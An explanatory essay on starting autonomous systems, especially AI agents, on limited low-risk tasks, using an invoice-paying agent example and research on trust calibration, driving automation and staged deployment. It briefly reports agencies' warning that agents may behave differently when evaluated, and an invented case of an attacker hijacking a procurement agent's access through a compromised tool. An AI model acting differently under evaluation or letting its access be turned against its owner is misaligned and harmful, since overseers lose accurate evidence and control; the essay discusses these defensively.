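# Starting autonomous systems on limited, low-risk tasks to build safe reliance

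## What does it mean to start an autonomous system on limited, low-risk tasks?

An autonomous system carries out tasks without a person directing each step. Examples include driverless cars, some programs that read medical scans, and AI agents, which plan and take actions through software tools with little human intervention. Organisations that bring in such a system often start it on a few tasks where a mistake would do little harm. They tell the people who work with it where it performs well and where it does not, and they give it more to do as evidence builds up. This approach has a history in driving, military aviation and medicine. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), cyber-security agencies from five countries now recommend it for AI agents.

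Suppose a wholesaler buys an AI agent to pay its suppliers. The agent reads each emailed invoice, compares it with the purchase order and the delivery note, and sends the payment through the firm's bank. For the first few months, the firm lets it pay only bills under £500 from suppliers the firm has paid before, to bank accounts already on file. If the agent pays one of these bills twice, the supplier will almost certainly return the money or take it off the next bill. The accounts clerks still handle every other invoice. In a year or two, the agent might be paying bills of £50,000, if its record justifies that.

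### What the firm can limit

The wholesaler has restricted its agent in four separate ways, and it can loosen any one of them while leaving the rest in place.

| Limit | First stage | A possible later stage |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Pay bills under £500 from known suppliers | Pay bills up to £50,000; set up new suppliers |
| Conditions | Invoices in sterling that match a purchase order, on days when a clerk is at work | Foreign currencies, part-deliveries, weekends |
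| Authority to act | Pay, with a clerk checking every payment the same day | Pay, with a clerk checking a sample |
| Scale | One branch, at most 40 payments a day | All branches, with a much higher daily cap |

The agent's task scope is the set of tasks and actions that the firm permits it to carry out.

The most useful vocabulary for describing conditions comes from automated driving. An operational design domain is the set of conditions in which developers designed a driving system to function. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), an entry in the British standards body's vocabulary, takes this wording from a standard by SAE International, an engineering society. The conditions can restrict weather, geography, time of day, traffic or the type of road. Guidance from the University of York adds that the vehicle must drive safely while the conditions hold, detect when they stop holding,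 and then reach a safe state, either by returning control to a human driver or by bringing itself to a condition of minimum risk. If the developers cannot demonstrate enough safety inside the conditions they chose, they may have to narrow them. The invoice agent also needs to detect when a bill falls outside its permitted conditions. If a bill in euros arrives during the sterling-only stage, the agent should pass it to a clerk. An agent that reads €480 as £480 and pays the bill has left its permitted conditions without anybody noticing.

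A system's operating envelope is the set of tasks and conditions in which tests or use have shown it to work acceptably. The envelope can be smaller than the designers intended. A vendor may have built the invoice agent for six languages, while the wholesaler has evidence only that it works in English. NIST, the US standards institute, uses a similar phrase in a more technical sense. In 2021 it proposed an "operating envelope specification", a structured description of the driving environment that lets engineers calculate how a vehicle should perform there.

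Authority to act concerns how much the system may do before a person steps in. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) sorts agents into five levels by the role left to the user. At level two the user is a collaborator, who plans and works alongside the agent and can take over at any point. At level four the user is an approver, whom the agent consults only when it fails, reaches a high-risk state or needs consent for a consequential action. At level five the user is an observer, who can only monitor an activity log and use an emergency off switch. A firm could run much the same software at several of these levels, and *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) bases its scheme on that point. It rates what an agent is technically able to do on one scale and the autonomy an organisation allows it on another. The capability rating informs the permission but does not settle it. An agent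 classed as a "junior operator" can receive autonomy level A3 at most, and its owner may well decide on less.

A person's approval does not make an action easier to undo. Whether an action needs approval depends on how the organisation has arranged the work, whereas *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) treats reversibility as a property of the action itself, fixed by what the software tool does and how difficult or expensive the action would be to undo in practice. If a clerk approves a transfer to a fraudster's account, the money is no easier to recover. Having a clerk check payments and restricting the agent to suppliers who will refund the money therefore protect the wholesaler in different ways.

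Scale is perhaps the limit people forget most easily, because each payment looks harmless. Forty payments a day of just under £500 come to nearly £20,000. Software errors also tend to repeat. If a clerk misreads a supplier's discount terms, a colleague may well process that supplier's next invoice correctly, but an agent that makes the same mistake is likely to repeat it on every invoice from that supplier, at every branch, until someone catches it.

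### Easy tasks and low-stakes tasks

A task's stakes are how much harm an error would do and how hard it would be to reverse, which is distinct from the task's difficulty. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), which catalogues the properties of tasks given to AI agents, lists difficulty and stakes separately, as complexity and criticality. Complexity tends to rise with the number of sub-steps and the reasoning they require. Criticality covers the importance of the task and the severity of a failure.

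A task is low-risk if a mistake would do little harm, however difficult the task is. Consider a wholesaler that uses an agent to help with its accounts. Paying a £60,000 invoice is as easy as paying one for £60, because the agent only has to match the figures, select the account and send the transfer. But a mistake with the larger invoice could leave the firm unable to meet its payroll. Explaining a £90 dispute with a supplier might defeat an experienced bookkeeper if the answer lies in three years of part-deliveries, returned pallets and credit notes. Yet if the agent only drafts an explanation for a clerk to read, a wrong answer wastes twenty minutes. A firm that chooses the agent's first tasks by how easy they are could end up handing it the large invoices and keeping the £90 dispute for its staff, when roughly the opposite would be safer.

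*Intelligent AI Delegation* also lists verifiability, meaning how easily someone can check the result. This matters to a cautious start because the firm learns nothing from an error that nobody detects. Suppose a rounding fault makes the agent overpay hundreds of bills by a few pence each. If no clerk compares the totals with the purchase orders, the firm will keep recording the trial as error-free. A good starter task is therefore one where errors are both minor and easy to detect.

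### How the limits widen

Staged deployment means putting a system into use in steps, each wider than the last and each conditional on evidence from the one before. *A Framework for Discussing Trust in Increasingly Autonomous Systems* (2017), from MITRE, an American non-profit that does research for government, describes constraining a system's behaviour at first to limit the consequences of failure, then relaxing the constraints as confidence grows. MITRE compares this with the rules for twin-engined airliners on long routes, which let an airline fly further from the nearest suitable diversion airport as confidence in an engine's reliability increases. The airline can gain this authority without any change to the aircraft, because the permission depends on the accumulated evidence of reliability.

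A gate is a condition, set in advance, that the system must meet before it moves to the next stage. The wholesaler might decide in January that the agent can handle bills up to £2,000 once clerks have checked 1,000 of its payments and found no more than two errors, neither of them a payment to the wrong company. Setting the figures beforehand helps because by June the finance director will be used to the time the agent saves and may be tempted to accept four errors.

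Rollback is the return of a system to a narrower scope or closer supervision after a failure. Organisations can find it awkward. *HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams in which people and AI agents share the work, warns that organisations under pressure to produce more will "ratchet delegation upward". It recommends treating a cut in an agent's autonomy as an ordinary operational decision, without stigma, and keeping a register of what the team has delegated, with how much autonomy, why and with what results. At the wholesaler, this would let a clerk put the agent back to £500 on a bad morning without calling a meeting. Rollback of this kind restricts only future payments. It does not return money already sent to the wrong account, which the wholesaler can get back only if the original payment was recoverable.

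### Reliance, trust and calibration

Beyond the limits on the system itself, the clerks have to decide how much to rely on it. Reliance means acting on a system's output, or leaving a task to it, without doing or checking the work oneself. A clerk who rechecks every payment against the delivery note relies on the agent very little, even though the agent sends the money, while one who checks a payment in twenty relies on it a good deal.

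Reliance is a behaviour, whereas trust is an attitude. Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004), a review that later work often starts from, defines trust as the expectation that an agent, whether a machine or a person, will help someone achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Trust influences reliance, but so do workload, time pressure and self-confidence. A clerk with 300 payments to review before six o'clock may approve them all despite thinking poorly of the agent. Another may think highly of it but still enter invoices by hand, because correcting its settings would take longer. A survey of staff trust would miss both cases, so a firm that wants to know about reliance has to look at what people check. *Trusted Partners* (Konaev, Huang and Chahal, 2021), a study of military AI, notes that trust is hard to measure directly and that researchers use both surveys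 and behavioural measures, such as whether people take a system's advice.

MITRE separates trust from trustworthiness, which is the system's real competence given its authority and the consequences of what it might do. People cannot always observe trustworthiness, and they base their trust on the evidence and impressions they have. Calibration matters because trust and trustworthiness can therefore differ. Lee and See define calibration as the correspondence between a person's trust and the automation's capabilities. Reliance is a behaviour, and it is calibrated when it matches how well the system performs the task at hand. Overreliance is relying on a system more than its performance warrants, and underreliance is relying on it less. These terms correspond closely to "misuse" and "disuse" in Parasuraman and Riley (1997), who define misuse as overreliance on automation and disuse as its neglect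 or underutilisation.

Lee and See give examples of each. An automated navigation system on the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Some operators in paper mills rejected automated controllers and so lost part of their benefit.

Parasuraman and Riley say disuse is commonly caused by false alarms, which multiply when designers ignore how rare the problem is. Suppose the invoice agent also flags suspected fraud, and 10 invoices in 10,000 are fraudulent. If the agent catches all ten and wrongly flags only 2% of the honest ones, it raises about 200 false alarms, so about one flag in 21 is correct. Clerks who have opened a dozen flagged invoices and found nothing wrong will probably begin to skip them, even though the agent has missed no fraud.

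The words "on the task at hand" matter in the definition. Lee and See use "functional specificity" for how far a person's trust distinguishes between the parts and modes of a system. Suppose the agent now handles 1,000 sterling bills a month, with one error in every 500, and 100 foreign-currency bills, with one error in every ten. That makes about 12 errors a month. A clerk who checks a fifth of each kind makes 220 checks and, if each check is reliable, finds two or three errors. She would find about ten with the same number of checks if she examined every foreign-currency bill and used the remaining checks on sterling ones. Her overall confidence in the agent could be reasonable in both cases.

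### Two aims

Starting an autonomous system on limited, low-risk tasks lets an organisation find out whether the system deserves to be relied on while its mistakes can do little harm. It also lets people learn how far to rely on it.

On 2 April 2003, as Konaev and colleagues recount, an American Patriot missile-defence system in Iraq misclassified a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. An officer ordered the launchers to "ready", and because the system was in automatic engagement mode, it fired within seconds and killed the pilot. The machine made the classification error, but investigators also partly blamed the operators' uncritical trust in automation. The crews had had too little training in telling hostile missiles and aircraft from friendly aircraft.

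A trial can show what the agent does reliably without teaching staff when to rely on it, and the reverse can also happen. The wholesaler's finance director might check every payment, log every error and correctly conclude that the agent is fit to pay sterling bills up to £2,000. If she never shares the log with the clerks, they will keep working from impressions, some rechecking everything and others approving whatever appears on the screen. Or the clerks might learn which suppliers' layouts confuse the agent and check exactly those bills, while the trial has included no invoice above £500. Their reliance on the agent is then well calibrated for its current work, but the firm still has no direct evidence of how it would handle a bill for £50,000.

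## Why begin with tasks on which failure is cheap?

When the wholesaler first switches its agent on, nobody knows how often it will pay a bill wrongly. The vendor may have an error rate from its own tests, but those tests used other companies' invoices, and the wholesaler's suppliers have their own layouts and discount terms. The wholesaler has a much better idea of what a wrong payment would cost. Because it decides which payments the agent makes, it can limit that cost before it knows the error rate.

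### The arithmetic of a trial

Expected harm is the average loss the firm should plan for:

expected harm = number of actions × error rate × average loss per error

Suppose the agent will make 1,000 payments in its trial, and the finance director thinks its error rate could be anywhere from 0.1% to 5%. She estimates that an error will cost about £20 on a small bill from a known supplier, mostly for the time a clerk spends getting the money back, and an average of £20,000 on a large bill, because some of the money sent to the wrong account will never be recovered.

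| Error rate | Errors in 1,000 payments | Harm if each error loses £20 | Harm if each error loses £20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 | £20 | £20,000 |
| 1% | 10 | £200 | £200,000 |
| 5% | 50 | £1,000 | £1,000,000 |

The finance director cannot tell whether the system's error rate is 5% or 0.1%. If she starts with small bills, she does not need to know, because the loss on small bills at the higher rate (£1,000) is a twentieth of the loss on large bills at the lower rate (£20,000). Cutting the error rate from 5% to 0.1% would divide the loss by 50, but might take the vendor a year. Moving from large bills to small ones divides it by 1,000, and she can do that on the first morning by setting a spending limit.

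She could also reduce the harm by letting the agent make fewer payments. At an error rate of 1%, ten large payments have an expected harm of £2,000, which the firm could bear. But there is a 90% chance that none of them would contain an error, so she would learn very little about the rate. A thousand small payments at the same rate would produce about ten errors, which would cost her about £200 in total. When the stakes are low, the firm can afford to run the agent often enough to find out how it fails.

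An average can hide a bad week, because an agent tends to repeat its mistakes and its errors may cluster. The firm's daily limits would keep its loss below £20,000 before a clerk checked the payments, even if every payment in a day were wrong and no supplier returned any money.

The £20 estimate also holds only if the agent can do nothing worse than mispay a small bill. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies describe an invented case in which an organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only once, at the start. An attacker breaks into a low-risk tool that the agent uses and gains the agent's access. The attacker can then alter contracts and approve payments without setting off an alert, and the logs look legitimate because the actions appear to be those of a trusted agent. If the wholesaler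 tells its agent to pay only small bills but gives it the password to the whole bank account, the wholesaler could lose everything in the account.

### Learning from small mistakes

People who work with the system also learn from small, frequent tasks. At 40 payments a day and an error rate of 1%, the clerks will see a mistake every two or three days. If the agent paid only two large bills a week at the same error rate, it would make a mistake about once a year, and the clerk who dealt with the last one may have left. When feedback is quick, the clerk can still compare the invoice with the payment and work out what caused the mistake. And since the supplier will return the money, she can let the agent finish a doubtful payment and see what happens.

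A related idea is that people learn a complicated system faster if it starts out restricted. Carroll and Carrithers tested this with a version of a commercial word processor that disabled some functions beginners rarely need but that often lead them into errors. *Blocking Learner Error States in a Training-Wheels System* (1984) reports that novices learned more efficiently with this version in two experiments, one on learning by doing and one on learning from a manual.

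*Learning to Use Complex Computer Technology* (McGrenere, 1998) reviews two such studies. Each compared the restricted version with the full one using twelve novices. Novices who selected a blocked function saw a message that it was unavailable. The researchers defined an error as any departure from the steps needed to create and print a document.

- In one study, the training-wheels group finished a simple task 21% faster than the group with the full system and spent significantly less time recovering from errors. They also did better on a comprehension test and showed a more positive attitude to work on a questionnaire.
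- In the other, the training-wheels group made significantly fewer errors, but the two groups did not differ significantly on comprehension or attitude.

Each study had only twelve people, so a few quick learners could have shifted the results. The benefit to comprehension also appeared only once. The gain in speed is easier to explain, because novices on the full system spent almost a quarter of their time recovering from errors that the restricted version prevented.

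To test whether a sheltered start leaves people unprepared for the full system, Catrambone and Carroll (1987), in *Learning a word processing system with training wheels and guided exploration*, moved learners from the restricted version to the complete one. Those learners were better at its advanced editing functions than people who had trained only on the complete system. For complex methods, however, another text-editing experiment found that people who trained under complete constraint did worse on the test than people who could try anything, were told whether they were following the method and could reset the system at any time. This favours tasks on which learners can make mistakes and undo them, which is closer to what the wholesaler is doing.

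The experiments support only part of the case for a cautious start. They give some evidence that people learn to operate a restricted system faster, but they did not measure whether people learn how far to rely on one. A word processor does what its user tells it, and Carroll and Carrithers blocked the users' own errors. The wholesaler's clerks have to learn about the agent's errors, and they can do that only if the trial lets some of those errors happen.

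### Who recommends a gradual start

The five countries' cyber-security agencies recommend staged deployment, which they call progressive deployment, to limit the initial risk until operators and users know the system better and understand its limitations. The NSA, the American signals-intelligence agency, co-wrote the guidance and announced it on 30 April 2026, addressing it in particular to critical infrastructure and the defence sector (NSA, 2026).

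The agencies doubt that testing before deployment can establish how an agent will behave. They warn that small changes in wording can alter the results of existing security evaluations, that these evaluations only partly reproduce real conditions, and that agents may behave differently during evaluation. If they are right, even an organisation that tests carefully will begin with a wide range of plausible error rates. Control over the loss per error is most valuable when the error rate is this uncertain.

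Their advice is in one respect stricter than "start small", because the introduction tells organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. The section on progressive deployment, however, describes how to widen an agent's scope over time. The conclusion partly reconciles the two by advising organisations to begin with clearly defined low-risk tasks and, until security practices and standards mature, to put resilience, reversibility and containing risk ahead of efficiency. On that reading, the wholesaler could extend its agent from one branch to five this year, but should be slow to let it pay £50,000 bills even if its record is excellent.

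In *Miscalibration of Trust in Human Machine Teaming*, Christianson, Cooke and Herdt (2023), two American officers and a researcher, make a similar recommendation for the armed forces. They want militaries to bring AI into training and other exercises before fully certifying it, so that operators become familiar with it and problems come to light. They worry more about the people than about the software, arguing that people often take more risks with a technology once they believe it is safe. They cite research in which drivers with anti-lock brakes drove faster and closer to the car in front, though they acknowledge that later work found the link between safety measures and risk-taking less clear-cut than the economist Sam Peltzman, its first proponent, had concluded.

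Their example of good practice is the US Air Force's 350th Spectrum Warfare Wing, which works on electromagnetic warfare, the contest over radar and radio signals. The Air Force eventually wants a system that adjusts to an enemy's threats in real time or near real time. The wing is starting by using machine learning to speed up reprogramming aircraft software, which can take several years. Faster reprogramming is clearly useful, and the work gives engineers and operators practice with the methods before anyone depends on them in combat. However, Christianson was about to become the wing's vice commander, and the article contains no results from the programme.

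### How far the Boeing 737 MAX supports the argument

Christianson and colleagues use the Boeing 737 MAX as a warning. Lion Air Flight 610 crashed in October 2018, killing all 189 people on board, and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed a few months later, also killing everyone. In both cases, a sensor that measures the angle of the wing to the airflow sent false readings to the flight computer, and the automated Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) repeatedly pushed the aircraft into a dive. Airlines could not fly the 737 MAX for 20 months, which cost Boeing over $20 billion.

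Boeing had moved the engines on the wing to save fuel, which changed how the aircraft handled, so it added the software to make the new model fly like the older 737. Boeing could then sell the model as an update and avoid the extensive pilot training that a new type would have required. According to Christianson and colleagues, testing revealed some problems, but Boeing trusted the software because its earlier flight-control systems had been reliable, and the regulator trusted Boeing.

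Christianson and colleagues concede that the software was not true AI, but the example is still relevant because a company can also trust conventional software too much. It is less clear whether a gradual introduction would have prevented the crashes. They blame "erroneous code" at one point, but they also describe a false sensor reading and a design decision about how the software should respond to such readings. If Boeing had flown a few aircraft for a few months, it might never have encountered a faulty sensor, and it would have finished the trial with a clean record and the same design. There is also no low-risk version of a passenger flight to begin with.

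The case supports their proposal to put new software into training first. An instructor can feed a false reading into a simulator so that pilots learn what the aircraft will do without risking anyone's life. The case also shows the danger of carrying trust over from one use to another. Boeing's earlier systems had earned their reputation in different work, much as the wholesaler's agent might earn one handling £200 bills before somebody puts it in charge of the payroll. But the crashes are weak evidence for starting on low-stakes tasks, since the main failures were in the design, the certification and what pilots had the chance to learn.

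### The cost of waiting

Caution can lead to more deaths if it keeps a safer system off the road. More than 37,000 people died on American roads in 2016. *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes a model that Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, an American policy institute, built to estimate how many lives could be lost by waiting. They ran 500 scenarios with different assumptions about how quickly self-driving cars would improve and how quickly people would adopt them.

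In one scenario, self-driving cars go on sale in 2020, when they are 10% safer than the average human driver. They improve until they are about 90% safer in 2035, and 40 years after their launch they account for 80% of the miles Americans travel. By 2070 they have saved about 1.1 million lives. In a second scenario, regulators require the cars to be nearly perfect, so they don't go on sale until 2040. People adopt them faster, and they account for 80% of miles after 30 years, but by 2070 they have saved only 580,000 lives, about 520,000 fewer than in the first scenario.

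The argument also counts against the claim that a small start is good for learning. Kalra and Groves assume that cars improve by driving, so a small test fleet gathers experience more slowly than a large one. If that is right, a tight limit on scale delays both the benefits and the improvement that is supposed to justify lifting the limit. Waiting did not save more lives in the long run under any of the conditions they explored. It came close only where the cars improved quickly without widespread use, which they thought implausible.

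Later evidence strengthens the objection. Noema's *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage* reports that Waymo's self-driving taxis have covered more than 220 million miles with 94% fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse than human drivers on the same roads. The safer a system turns out to be, the more people it could have protected while its developers or regulators held it back.

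For an ordinary business the objection is about money. Suppose the wholesaler spends £3 of a clerk's time processing an invoice by hand and £1 checking one that the agent has paid. If clerks check every payment, the firm saves £2,000 on 1,000 invoices. If the agent costs £2,500 over the same period, the firm loses £500 before counting any errors. If clerks checked only one payment in twenty, the saving would rise to £2,950, and the firm would be £250 ahead after paying for the agent and ten £20 errors. So the cautious stage may lose money by design, and an agent that never leaves it may never pay for itself. The 2026 guidance suggests that organisations also consider reducing or eliminating low-value processes. The wholesaler, for example, might do better to ask its smaller suppliers for one bill a month.

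### What caution can answer

RAND's two scenarios compare an early launch with a late one, and a limited launch is also an early launch. Even in the 2020 scenario, the cars take 40 years to reach 80% of miles, so the estimate of 1.1 million lives does not depend on putting them everywhere at once. The model is evidence against keeping a system out of use until it is nearly perfect, and against holding it at an early stage after the evidence justifies wider use. It is much weaker evidence against starting in one city.

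The early scenario also begins with cars that are 10% safer than human drivers, but RAND acknowledges that there was no accepted method for telling whether a car had reached a given level of safety. If the cars were in fact 10% more dangerous, introducing them early would initially increase deaths. Suppose self-driving cars had done 1% of American driving in 2016, a share that would otherwise have led to about 370 deaths. Cars that were 10% safer would have saved 37 lives, and cars that were 10% more dangerous would have killed 37 more people. If they had done all the driving, both figures would have been 3,700. A limited start gives up some of the possible benefit to find out whether the cars are safer or more dangerous than human drivers.

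Kalra herself thought the right time to launch was probably somewhere between when cars are barely better than average and when they are nearly perfect. A serious crash, even by a relatively safe car, could provoke a backlash that halts the industry and causes the greatest loss of life in the long term. (RAND disclosed that her husband was president of a self-driving company at the time and said he had no influence on the report.) Koopman, in *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, likewise treats a reduction in total harm as only the starting point for deciding whether a car is safe enough. He points out that many people are still afraid of the technology, despite companies' claims about lives saved.

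How much a firm gives up by starting small depends on which tasks provide the benefits. A clerk spends about as long on a £60 invoice as on a £60,000 one, so a wholesaler with hundreds of small bills and a handful of large ones can get most of the time savings by automating the small ones and leaving the large ones to people. A self-driving car, however, can prevent fatal crashes only by driving on roads where they happen, so the harm from delay is a more serious objection there than in an accounts office.

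The wholesaler should also count its clerks' mistakes. Suppose they pay 0.2% of large bills wrongly and each error costs £20,000. Errors on 1,000 large bills would then cost the firm £40,000. Giving those bills to the agent would save £20,000 if its error rate is 0.1%, but would cost an extra £960,000 if the rate is 5%. While the firm is that unsure of the agent's error rate, it should leave large bills to the clerks.

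But suppose a long record later narrows the agent's plausible error rate to between 0.05% and 0.3%. Handing over 1,000 large bills could then save the firm up to £30,000 in errors or cost it up to £20,000 more. It would also save about £3,000 of clerks' time if they no longer had to check each bill. Further delay would be hard to defend if the error rate measured on small bills also held for large ones, which the firm would have to establish separately.

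## How should training tell users where a system works and where it does not?

After a few months of small payments, the finance director will know which bills the agent tends to get wrong. The clerks need to know this too, in a form they can use when they have 40 payments to check and are being interrupted. A warning that "the agent is generally reliable but may make mistakes" applies to almost any system and doesn't help a clerk decide which bills to check more carefully.

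### What a statement of limits contains

A usable statement of a system's operating envelope lists the tasks the system may do, the conditions that must hold, its known ways of failing, the signs that a limit is near, and what the user must do when those signs appear. The wholesaler's statement could fit on a sheet beside the clerk's screen. Suppose the finance director has already run the agent on 600 of the firm's old invoices without letting it pay any.

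| Part | On the clerks' sheet |
|---|---|
| Permitted tasks | The agent pays bills under £500 from suppliers the firm has paid before, to the bank account on file. It must never add a supplier or change bank details. |
| Required conditions | Sterling. A typed PDF in English. One purchase order and one delivery note, both already in the system. A clerk on duty. |
| Known failures | Scanned paper bills: wrong total on 9 of 40 in testing, because the agent has to decipher a picture of the text. Early-payment discounts: missed on 4 of 25, because suppliers word them differently. All other bills: 1 error in 535. Credit notes: nobody has tested them. |
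| Signs that a limit is near | A familiar supplier's invoice has a new layout. Two bills from one supplier show the same amount in the same week. The agent's log shows that it matched a bill by supplier name instead of order number. |
| What to do | If the agent has not paid, press Hold and process the bill by hand. If it has paid, ask the supplier for the money back the same day. Write the invoice number in the error log. After two holds for the same reason in a day, switch the agent off for that supplier and tell the finance director. |

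The error counts show the clerk where to spend her time, which a list of weaknesses without numbers would not. The reasons help her with cases the training does not cover. If she knows why scans cause trouble, she can guess that a phone photograph of a bill will too.

The sheet lists credit notes because nobody has tested the system on them, which is different from knowing that it works or fails. If the sheet left them out, a clerk might reasonably assume that using the system for them was allowed.

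### Driving standards and EU law

Engineers do something similar when they write an operational design domain for a car. The term comes from J3016, SAE International's standard that sorts driving automation into numbered levels. The current edition is *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). Under J3016, a domain applies to a particular system or feature, so one car can have a motorway feature and a parking feature with different domains.

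The *OpenODD Concept Paper* from ASAM, a vehicle standards body, gives two examples of operating domains. A low-speed shuttle might run on fixed routes through a town, among pedestrians and cyclists. A motorway system might work only on a four-lane divided road in dry weather. Neither domain contains the other, so evidence from the shuttle would not justify using its software on the motorway. An ISO standard, *Road Vehicles*, provides a hierarchy of conditions and a format for recording them, mainly for cars at Levels 3 and 4. A Level 5 car would have an unlimited domain.

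A domain describes the conditions in which a system is designed to work, and the level of automation determines what the person must do when those conditions end. At Level 3, the car can ask the person in the driver's seat to take over, so that person must be ready. At Level 4, the car must reach a safe state without help. The clerks likewise need to know what they must do when the agent receives a bill outside its domain. If the agent holds a bill in euros until somebody looks at it, the clerk doesn't have to respond immediately.

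The EU AI Act makes a statement of limits a legal duty for high-risk systems. These include AI for certain listed uses, such as hiring, and AI in some products that other EU safety laws already cover. Under the European Commission's *Article 13*, in the text consolidated as at 27 July 2026, the developer must give the organisation using the system instructions that include:

- the system's intended purpose
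- its accuracy, and the known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect it
- known or foreseeable circumstances in which using the system could put health, safety or fundamental rights at risk
- where appropriate, how it performs for particular groups of people
- the measures for human oversight.

The duty does not apply yet. According to *Article 13* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, it takes effect on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act and on 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I.

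Paying suppliers is not on the list of high-risk uses, so Article 13 would probably not require the vendor to give the wholesaler anything. The wholesaler could still ask for the information Article 13 covers before it signs a contract. It would then have to write the clerks' sheet itself, because Article 13 governs what the developer gives the organisation, and a vendor's manual would not list which of the wholesaler's suppliers still send paper invoices.

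### Telling drivers about cruise control

A vendor may worry that a frank list of failures will discourage users. Beggiato and Krems tested this in 2013 with adaptive cruise control, which holds a car at a set speed and slows it to keep its distance from the car in front. Its sensors cannot handle every situation, so the driver sometimes has to step in.

Beggiato's thesis, *Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes*, describes an experiment with 51 drivers in three matched groups of 17. One group received a correct description of the system, the second an idealised description that left out its problems, and the third a description that included problems that never occurred. All the drivers then used the same system on the same 56 km of simulated motorway three times within six weeks.

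Drivers also worked on a visual task during each drive. A driver who expects trouble should look at the task less, so the researchers used how quickly drivers completed it to measure their awareness of the road. The results depended on whether drivers had been warned of a problem and whether they encountered it.

| Drivers' experience of a problem | Attention to the road | Trust over the three drives |
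|---|---|---|
| Knew about it and met it | Increased when the situation arose, from the start | Grew steadily |
| Met it without warning | Increased only after the first encounter | Fell and did not recover |
| Expected it but never met it | Had declined by the second drive | Started lower, then grew |

By the end, all three groups' understanding of the system had moved towards the correct description, but the drivers who had received the idealised account trusted the same system less than the others did. Concealing the problems had raised trust slightly at the beginning and lowered it by more later. The groups were small and nobody could get hurt, but the attention measure makes the finding more persuasive than trust ratings alone would, because it shows that drivers who knew the limits behaved differently in the situations where it mattered.

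*Building Trust in Highly Automated and Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) cites several studies, the earliest from 1996, in which a system's errors reduced trust only slightly among people who already knew its limits.

A study on real roads found a similar pattern. In *Learning and development of trust, acceptance and the mental model of ACC*, Beggiato, Pereira and colleagues followed 15 drivers who were new to adaptive cruise control. The drivers read the relevant parts of the owner's manual and then drove the same route ten times in two months. They learned most on the first drive, and their learning, trust and acceptance levelled off after the fifth, or about three and a half hours of driving. This suggests that the wholesaler should put most of its training into the clerks' first few days with the agent. All the drivers read the manual, so the study cannot show how much the reading contributed.

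### When knowledge raises trust in a poor system

If training calibrates trust, people should trust a good system more than a bad one. *Calibrating Trust through Knowledge* (Khastgir, Birrell and colleagues, 2018) tested two simulated self-driving cars at the University of Warwick. One could handle four of the five hazards on its route, such as a pedestrian suddenly changing direction, and the other could handle only one. Participants sat in the passenger seat with an emergency stop button. They rode once without information, then heard a prepared explanation of the car's abilities and limits and rode again. Of 56 people recruited, 48 finished, including 15 in a control group that received no explanation.

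| Before and after the explanation | Car that handled one hazard in five (21 people) | Car that handled four in five (12 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Average trust in the system | 32.4% → 65.4% | 54.2% → 70.5% |
| Needless stops per ride | 0.47 → 2.67 | 1.73 → 1.36 |
| Accidents per ride | 1 → 0.38 | 0.58 → 0.42 |

Passengers in the worse car became more cautious, even though their trust in it doubled and ended up close to trust in the better car. All 21 had an accident on the first ride and about eight did on the second, when they also stopped the car needlessly more than five times as often. Perhaps they rated their trust highly because they now knew what to expect from the car. The trust ratings alone look like a failure of calibration, and they miss the change in behaviour.

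The extra stops were worth making under the experiment's scoring, which deducted 200 points for a needless stop and 10,000 for a crash. The passengers made about 2.2 more needless stops per ride, which lost them 440 points, but had 0.62 fewer accidents, which avoided a loss of 6,200.

Two features of the design make the size of the effect uncertain. An accident ended the ride, so the first rides in the worse car were cut short, leaving less time for needless stops. Passengers also always received the explanation after the first ride, when they had already met some of the hazards, so practice could account for part of the fall in accidents. The control group's trust did not change significantly between rides, but its members switched cars, and Khastgir and colleagues give no accident figures for them. For the better car, the changes in stops and accidents were small enough to be due to chance.

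Most of the accidents happened because people pressed the button too late, rather than not at all. One passenger complained that the car gave no warnings. Knowing that a system fails at roundabouts is of limited use to someone who notices the failure only halfway round, so the clerks' sheet lists warning signs as well as failures.

The explanation also gave reasons for the system's limits. It described how a cheap camera recognises objects less well in poor visibility, instead of just stating that the system does not work in fog. Khastgir and colleagues expected people who knew the reason to anticipate trouble in situations nobody had listed. That is plausible, but the experiment cannot show that the reasons helped, because they did not give another group the rule alone.

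### Limits simple enough to learn

Some limits are much easier to learn than others. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, studied this with an online game about an assembly line. An AI called Marvin labelled each object as defective or sound, and the player either accepted the label or pressed a button to get the right answer. Accepting a correct label earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one cost 16 cents and pressing the button paid nothing. If *p* is the probability that Marvin is right, the average gain from accepting is

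4*p* − 16(1 − *p*) cents

which is positive only when *p* is above 0.8. Players therefore had to work out which objects Marvin got wrong. The researchers call the line between a system's successes and failures its error boundary. They hired 25 workers for each version of the game and discarded the lowest-scoring quarter, to remove people who were not really trying.

When Marvin failed on a single kind of object, players learned to press the button for it. One player noticed that Marvin was wrong about small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones. She made most of her mistakes before about the 45th round, while she was still working out that colour was irrelevant. Players scored lower when Marvin failed on two kinds of object, such as red squares and small circles, than when it failed on one. Scores also generally fell when the objects had more visible features, because players had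 more possible patterns to consider.

The consistency of Marvin's errors also mattered. When Marvin failed on only 70% or 85% of the problem objects but was always right about the rest, players still improved over time. When it failed on 85% of the problem objects and 15% of everything else, the share of players making the best choice stayed close to 50%.

The payments may partly explain that last result. When Marvin was wrong about 15% of ordinary objects, accepting its label for one earned an average of 1 cent, compared with 4 cents when it was always right about them. Players therefore had little to gain from telling the two kinds of object apart. They also had to discover the boundary by trial and error, which is harder than reading about it beforehand. Still, if people struggle to find a boundary with immediate feedback on every choice, they are unlikely to find it easy to remember from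 a sheet of paper.

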